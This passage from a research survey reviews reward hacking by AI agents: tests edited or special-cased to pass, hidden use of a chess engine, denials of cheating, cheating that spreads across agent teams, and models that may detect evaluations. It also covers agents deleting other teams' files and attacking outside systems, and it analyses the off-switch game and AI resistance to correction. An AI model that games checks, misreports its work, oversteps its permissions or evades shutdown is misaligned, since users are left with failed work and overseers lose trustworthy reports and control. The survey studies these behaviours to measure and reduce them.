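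It is hard to tell from a passed test whether an agent cheated. Zhong and colleagues solved this by changing the tests for standard programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. If a function should return 2 for some input according to the description, the changed test might accept only 3. They told agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed had cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another, but on only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone but wrote code that detected them and returned the expected answer.

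The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on short problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of a set with contradictory tests when told to pass all the tests, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. With the second prompt, o3 still cheated on 33%. On the larger projects, stricter wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating apparently happened because the agents had no good way to give up.

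The method measures what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly, a situation that is rare in ordinary work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids this limitation by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Of the seven agents tested, Kimi K2.5 cheated least, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most, at 76.1%. An explicit rule about valid solutions lowered the cheating rate by only about 6 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule than without it.

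### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on coding tasks from the company's production training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in unrelated situations and sometimes sabotaged code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented these wider effects, although the model still cheated. This suggests the wider effects came partly from what the cheating implied about how the model should behave in general.

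The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It also may not happen in every model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than the researchers expected. Cheating carried over to new coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family.

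Reinforcement learning can still affect how often models exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, reports that on such a benchmark DeepSeek-V3 exploited the shortcuts 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. This suggests that the further training raised the rate, but it is only one pair of models.

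Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* why penalising cheating detected during training can backfire: the penalty also rewards cheating that the detector misses, so a model may learn to hide it. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple detectors, this also removed some kinds of cheating that the detectors couldn't detect.

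### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent's cheating may influence the rest. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

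When agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. The share who cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% after they saw a cheat marked as accepted. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was marked as rejected, but most still copied it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated.

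Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. When single agents were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such message, which favours the permission explanation. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which showed them a method without giving them permission. Seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%.

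To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

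That last result suggests that how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. The influence seems to have lasted mainly as long as the cheat stayed in the agent's context. The model also matters, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

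### Whether the newest models cheat less

Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (6 December 2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The measurements come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

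| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Some companies' newer models also cheated less than their older ones, as the figures for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 show. The exact order means little with so few runs, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but an error of that size can't explain a gap between 1% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

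A low score could mean that a model has learned to behave well, or that it has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, but it gives anyone who relies on such scores a reason to find out whether it did.

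The results also vary from test to test. On peralice's benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%, but both cheated 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's. In Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends against pooling such rates. It recommends that researchers report what counted as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, how many times they ran each task, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

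Tests in cybersecurity gave less favourable results than Gray Swan's. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on such tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Instructions that banned specific behaviour and threatened failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Both studies came out in July, before the newest models in Gray Swan's table.

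Measuring cheating has become easier in some respects. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model acting as judge was very good at spotting clear cases in programming tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) needs no judge because it plants loopholes in 89 coding environments and automatically records when an agent uses one, but this method can't reveal exploits that the designers never thought of. Judges are also less reliable on larger, more complicated projects, where the language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught only 42% to 65% of cheating, compared with 86% to 89% on short problems.

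### Bad goals and ambiguous instructions

An agent may take a forbidden shortcut because it learned in training to value the score above the rules, or because it didn't understand that the shortcut was forbidden. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small chess experiment that shows how easily researchers can confuse these two causes when testing an agent.

Hoang repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition requiring the decisions to come from the model's own thinking. With this change, Astra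 did not use the engine in any of the 5 runs and lost every game.

Hoang also tried shorter changes. When asked to use its "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", Astra used the engine in 1 of 10 runs. Neither wording explicitly banned the engine.

The samples are small. Even if Astra's true rate of using the engine with the definition were 40%, it would avoid the engine in all five runs about 8% of the time. But chance is very unlikely to explain the whole change from 20 out of 20. The experiment is good evidence that Astra's pursuit of a win in this task depended on its instructions, because it gave up the score once they were clear. However, the experiment covers only one model and one game, and the definition may have worked partly by drawing attention to the issue. Astra's failure to mention the engine in the original runs is also a problem, whatever it thought the rules were, because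 a reader of its answer would have overestimated its skill at chess.

Brendan Long, a reader of Hoang's post, objected that people need an AI to do what they intend before they know which wording works. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt to find good short ones, which a user with a real task can't do. This is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't undermine Hoang's point about diagnosis. Developers can address ambiguity by writing clearer instructions and training models to ask about unclear ones, but clearer wording will not be enough if a model understands a rule and breaks it for a higher score.

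Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for some of the other results. Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade cheating on the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of impossible tasks even though the prompt included an instruction to stop if it found a faulty test. Still, Vaid's agents cheated far more after a message that code that passed the tests would be accepted, and they may have taken this as a reason to ignore the earlier rule.

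### What counts as reward hacking

In these experiments, the same name refers to somewhat different things. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is wrong from those where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A designer would fix the first by changing the reward and the second by repairing the environment. In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and so earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. One could blame either the bug or a reward that didn't require the plane to move.

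Researchers also disagree over whether the term "reward hacking" applies outside training. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training, and discusses loopholes in evaluation tasks as a related concern. Most tests of current agents use finished models, whose parameters don't change and which receive no reward for passing. Calling their cheating "reward hacking" suggests they learned it from a reward in training, which these tests can't establish.

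Definitions also differ in breadth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts only behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended goal. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Faisal reports that in one Gray Swan scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using. This was clearly bad work, but carelessness could explain it as easily as the pursuit of a score.

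For each case, it helps to ask whether the agent scored well while failing the true objective, and separately whether it broke a rule it had understood. The first question matters most to a user, who is left with a failed task whether or not the agent understood the rule. The second matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere, but few of the tests determine this.

### Reports from users

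Tests can't show what happens in everyday use, so some researchers collect complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* publishes 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 43.4% as "overeagerness". It rated about 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe.

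Such a collection can reveal kinds of failure that no benchmark covers and give researchers cases to investigate. It can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. A growing number of reports might only mean that more people use agents or post about them. The site describes its entries as reports, not verified events. A user may mistake an ordinary bug for cheating, or blame an agent for following a badly worded request.

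Some incidents outside the laboratory have firmer evidence. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes unauthorised actions online by agents in a British evaluation. Both incidents came to light because they affected other people's systems or happened under observation. Users' reports have the opposite bias from tests with planted loopholes, because users don't report an agent that fakes a result well enough to satisfy them.

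## Learning the objective from people and staying uncertain about it

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't describe it in a formula. Developers can therefore ask people to choose between examples and fit a reward to their choices. Russell goes further and proposes that machines remain uncertain about the true objective, so that they keep treating what people do as evidence about what they want. In both approaches, the designer needs a model of how people's choices relate to what they want, and that model can be wrong too.

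### Fitting a reward to people's choices

The usual method for chatbots starts with a language model writing two answers to the same question and a person picking the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

Second, they train a reward model on these choices, so that it can give any answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two answers, $A$ and $B$, into the probability that a person prefers $A$:

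$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores 1 point more than $B$, the formula predicts that people will choose $A$ 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points more, 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. If people choose $A$ three times out of four, the best-fitting gap in scores is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Adding 100 to the score of every answer doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

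Third, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

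Reward models remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, includes a reinforcement learning stage that uses an existing open reward model for all scoring and collects no new human choices. A separate penalty discourages long answers. Training on the unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged the language model's other abilities, especially coding.

The formula treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared reward. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The fitted reward is higher for short answers by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone short answers, whereas one that asked each user which length they prefer, and followed the answer, would satisfy them all.

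A reward model can also have a very low average error and still produce a bad policy, because the average is taken over the answers in the training data, not the ones the new policy will write. Suppose 60% of the answers in the data are correct, with a true value of 1, and 39.9% are wrong, with a value of 0. The remaining 0.1% cite invented sources and have a value of $-5$, but the people comparing answers didn't check the sources, so the reward model gives them $+3$. If it scores everything else perfectly, its average error is $0.001 \times 8 = 0.008$. A policy trained on it will learn to invent sources in every answer, each of which will score $+3$ but have a true value of $-5$.

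If $D$ is the distribution of answers in the data, $\hat r$ the learned reward and $r$ the true one, the error on the policy's own answers is limited only by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} \;\times\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\,|\hat r - r|$$

In the example, training has made invented sources 1,000 times as common, so the error grows from 0.008 to 8. This is one way to get the rise and fall in quality that OpenAI's researchers measured. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers helps for the same reason that DAgger helps an imitator, but only if people notice what is wrong with those answers.

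### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to rewards that designers write by hand. A designer writes a reward that works in the settings they have in mind, so it is good evidence about what they want in those settings but weak evidence about what they want in other settings.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that maximizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

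Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice writes for each type of terrain, $w^*$ the weights she would want, and $\phi(\xi)$ a count of each terrain along a route $\xi$. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good routes in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \text{ follows from } \tilde w \text{ in } \tilde M\,\big]\Big)$$

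The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and Alice can write either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If she dislikes grass, "avoid grass" leads to a route worth 2 points more to her, so she writes it with probability 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, "avoid grass" leads to a detour worth 1 point less to her, so she writes it with probability 0.27. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to the two cases and reads "avoid grass" should therefore be 77% confident that she dislikes grass.

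Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth $+10$ or $-10$ to her. No route in training crosses lava, so both values fit her reward equally well and the odds stay even. The average is 0, so a robot maximising its expected reward would still cross the lava to save time. Hadfield-Menell and Milli's team therefore made the robot choose the route with the best worst case across a sample of plausible rewards, which leads it to go around the lava.

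In simulation, the method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also worked well in a harder test, where the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square. The written reward in that test came from a regression on 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, with no lava, so its value for lava was arbitrary. All the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could classify lava as the target.

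A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if its set of possible rewards includes none close to the true one. Later methods get more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer chooses among candidate rewards. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments and the designer writes a reward for each, so the designer may have to consider lava before anyone deploys the robot.

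### When the designer misunderstands the environment

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer knows what a reward will lead to in training. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who has mixed up two buttons, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor rewards the robot for pressing the button they believe is safe, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in cases like this no reward works both in the robot's world and in the world as the supervisor imagines it, so there is no single "true reward" to recover.

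The example depends on how the paper defines a reward, which is attached to an action in a given state. The robot can't act after reaching an end state, so any reward has to favour one button or the other. A reward for reaching the safe state, whichever button leads there, would have worked. But designers often reward the steps they expect to be useful, as the research on self-driving cars showed, and a designer who is wrong about those steps gives misleading evidence.

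Mechergui and Sreedharan instead infer which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid. Their algorithm searches for a policy that meets all these possible expectations and queries the user about particular states if it can't find one. In tests on grids of up to 144 squares, it made between 1 and 14 queries on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design made none, but violated between 1 and 6 expectations on average. The algorithm needs the designer's beliefs about the environment as input, which is a demanding requirement.

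### The off-switch game

An *assistance game* puts the person and the machine in the same decision problem. They share a reward that depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$ and the machine doesn't. If $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, both want to maximise

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

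The robot has to infer $\theta$ from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it. Learning from comparisons is the special case where the person can act only by giving feedback.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small game of this kind to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch.

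*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) simplifies the robot's uncertainty to whether an action is good or bad. If the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-20$ otherwise, acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. Deferring to a perfect judge, who would allow the good action and stop the bad one, is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The table compares this case with one in which the robot is 98% sure the action is good.

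| | 60% chance of +10 | 98% chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.8 |
| Defer to someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Deferring is best if the person is wrong less than | 43% of the time | 3.9% of the time |

To get the last row, let $G$ be the expected gain from the good outcome and $L$ the expected loss from the bad one, each multiplied by its probability. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $(1-e)G - eL$, acting is worth $G - L$, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is therefore best when

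$$e < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G + L}$$

For the confident robot, $G = 9.8$ and $L = 0.4$, so the limit is $0.4/10.2 \approx 3.9\%$.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that, on average, a robot never does worse by letting a fully rational person decide whether it should act, and that it does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot useful information, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. A robot with this uncertainty therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if nobody programmed it to value the switch.

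Real people make mistakes, but perhaps fewer when more is at stake. The paper models this by letting the person allow the action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 5$, the person wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one only 2%. Almost all of the loss from these mistakes comes from stopping the good action. The confident robot would still act at once, because deferring is worth about 8.6, less than acting at once.

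Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

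### When a confident agent stops deferring

The main criticism of this approach is that a machine defers to people only while it expects to learn something by doing so. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to let them correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, called this the problem of "fully updated deference." It does little harm if the machine has learned the right thing, but if its model of people is wrong, it may stop deferring when they most need to correct it.

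Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot's faulty model puts it at 98%. The robot will act at once and average $-2$, whereas deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time would average 4.6. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

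In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed that if a robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot can keep making mistakes indefinitely, even as it gets more data.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a simple case where nothing the person does can correct the robot. The two take turns placing blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes the person wants. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. If the person wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but if they want the other shape, it has to go at the side. The robot assumes that the person chooses as if building alone, so it expects a side block half the time for the L and always for the other shape. If $b$ is its initial probability for the other shape, then after seeing a side block its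 probability is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the L. A block on top would have led it to assign the L an even higher probability. If the robot initially assigns the L a probability above two-thirds, no move by the person can stop it from finishing the L.

Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that interprets each move as a deliberate signal. It infers that someone who wanted the L would put the block on top, the clearer signal, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. They prove that one exchange is enough to identify the goal in tasks where each goal has its own distinguishing move. But the person has to know the code. Hadfield-Menell found in another setting that such codes can work perfectly when the person and the robot share one, but arbitrarily badly when they don't. Lazarski and Fisac reply that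 the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. This is an improvement on a robot that nobody can influence, though a user who wants an L and puts a block at the side without thinking will get the wrong shape.

Another reply is that the robot should allow for its model being wrong. Suppose the robot that calculates a 98% chance of a good outcome also thinks there is a 10% chance that this calculation is faulty and the true figure is 60%. Its overall estimate falls to 94.2%, and it will defer to anyone who is wrong less than about 11% of the time, whereas the limit was 3.9% before. But somebody has to choose that 10%, and the robot can only allow for the kinds of error its designers included.

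A third reply adds a preference for obeying shutdown commands, rather than relying on uncertainty alone to produce deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for losing another, so obeying the command can outrank any success at the task. Such a robot would obey even when it was confident that the person was mistaken. This is safer if the robot's model is wrong, but wasteful if the person really is mistaken.

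### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. A robot that plans under uncertainty has to consider how every action might change both the world and its own beliefs, so the number of possibilities grows extremely fast. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a game with over $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

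A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they pointed out that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building. In their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, a network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

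The algorithm also needs a model of the person to train with. Laidlaw and Bronstein's team compared eight such models. Two assumed that people build almost optimally, and completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. These two models were also the worst at predicting people's actions and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

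With the best type of model simulating the person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. If someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero would remove the other excess blocks.

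These results show that large assistance games are now feasible, but they don't test the main criticism. The researchers had plans for the houses the assistant trained on, and the test houses came from the same collection. A developer has no such collection of everything people want. The researchers also didn't compare the assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

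### Simulated users and real ones

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that language models could train the same way, with a second model playing the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). In each conversation, the simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, and AI judges given the goal scored the result. The assistants differed only in the simulated user they trained with.

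One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Such models tend to be too cooperative and write in unusually tidy sentences. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with this simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with another simulator, which had learned from messages that real users sent to chatbots, won 58%. Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when it was trained on real messages. In an automated test, the benefit of realistic simulated users was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where an answer's quality depends less on what a particular user wants.

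A person's genuine actions can mislead an assistant about what they want if they don't know all their options. Suppose someone always walks to work by a 20-minute route because they don't know about a 10-minute one. An assistant that assumes they considered both will infer that they like long walks, and more observations will make it more confident. To correct the mistake, it has to ask the person what they prefer or find out which routes they knew about.

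Language models often ask too few questions before starting a task. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on vague requests, such as "I need something to keep him busy". The models could question a simulated user before ranking 15 possible tasks. They put the right one first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing, compared with about 7% for guessing. GPT-5.4 usually committed to an interpretation within two turns. Further training improved a small model. The models tested are a generation behind the current ones and ran with little or no reasoning, so newer systems may do better.

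*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds of a game. In each round, the person acts on a preference that only they can see, and the assistant responds to the action. With 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair would earn. It also proves that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which real users won't do exactly.

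### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that the machine should satisfy people's preferences once it knows them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) lists several objections: reward functions may not be able to represent human values, preferences change over time, and a system that optimises for them may learn to manipulate people. A system scored on how well it satisfies its users can raise its score by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

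In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued more broadly against using preferences as the target. They argued that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good doctor, for example, follows professional standards rather than simply giving patients whatever they ask for.

Defenders of assistance games can answer that $\theta$ can include more than preferences in the everyday sense, such as the standards of a profession or a wish not to be manipulated. This makes the framework more flexible but $\theta$ harder to learn, because an assistant can't tell from people's choices whether it should serve the preferences they have now or those they would have on reflection.

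Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, which is how much the user's actions can influence what happens next. They do this to try to avoid inferring the user's goals. When a programmer is writing routine code, the next line is easy to guess, so typing it gives the programmer little influence. The assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. It learns to suggest the longest stretch of text whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and each word has a probability of 0.9, the suggestion stops after six words, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ and $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

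In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often. The study is small, and autocomplete is a forgiving test because the user sees every suggestion before accepting it. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment is a proxy for what the user wants. If most programmers make the same security mistake, for example, the faulty line is highly predictable, and the assistant will learn to suggest it.

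## Limiting how hard an objective is optimised

Learning from people can improve an objective, but some error usually remains. Other methods leave that error in place and restrict what an agent may do to raise its score.

A designer might first try giving the system a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which easily meets the target. Because a modest target doesn't rule out extreme plans, most proposals keep the agent close to something people already trust.

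### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the model before reinforcement learning. If $\hat r$ is the written reward, training maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

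The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The best policy makes each answer $y$ more or less common according to its score:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}$$

In the earlier example, a reward model scores answers with invented sources at $+3$ instead of $-5$. Suppose the reference policy produces the same mix of answers as before.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Answers with invented sources | Average score | Average true value |
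|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 83% | 2.66 | −3.99 |

A little pressure helps, because it mostly replaces wrong answers with correct ones. In their March paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is some written reward containing that much information and some $\lambda$ above zero with which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't cover every faulty reward, and it gives no way to find a good $\lambda$. In the example, the best value depends on how bad invented sources are and how often they occur, which the developer doesn't know.

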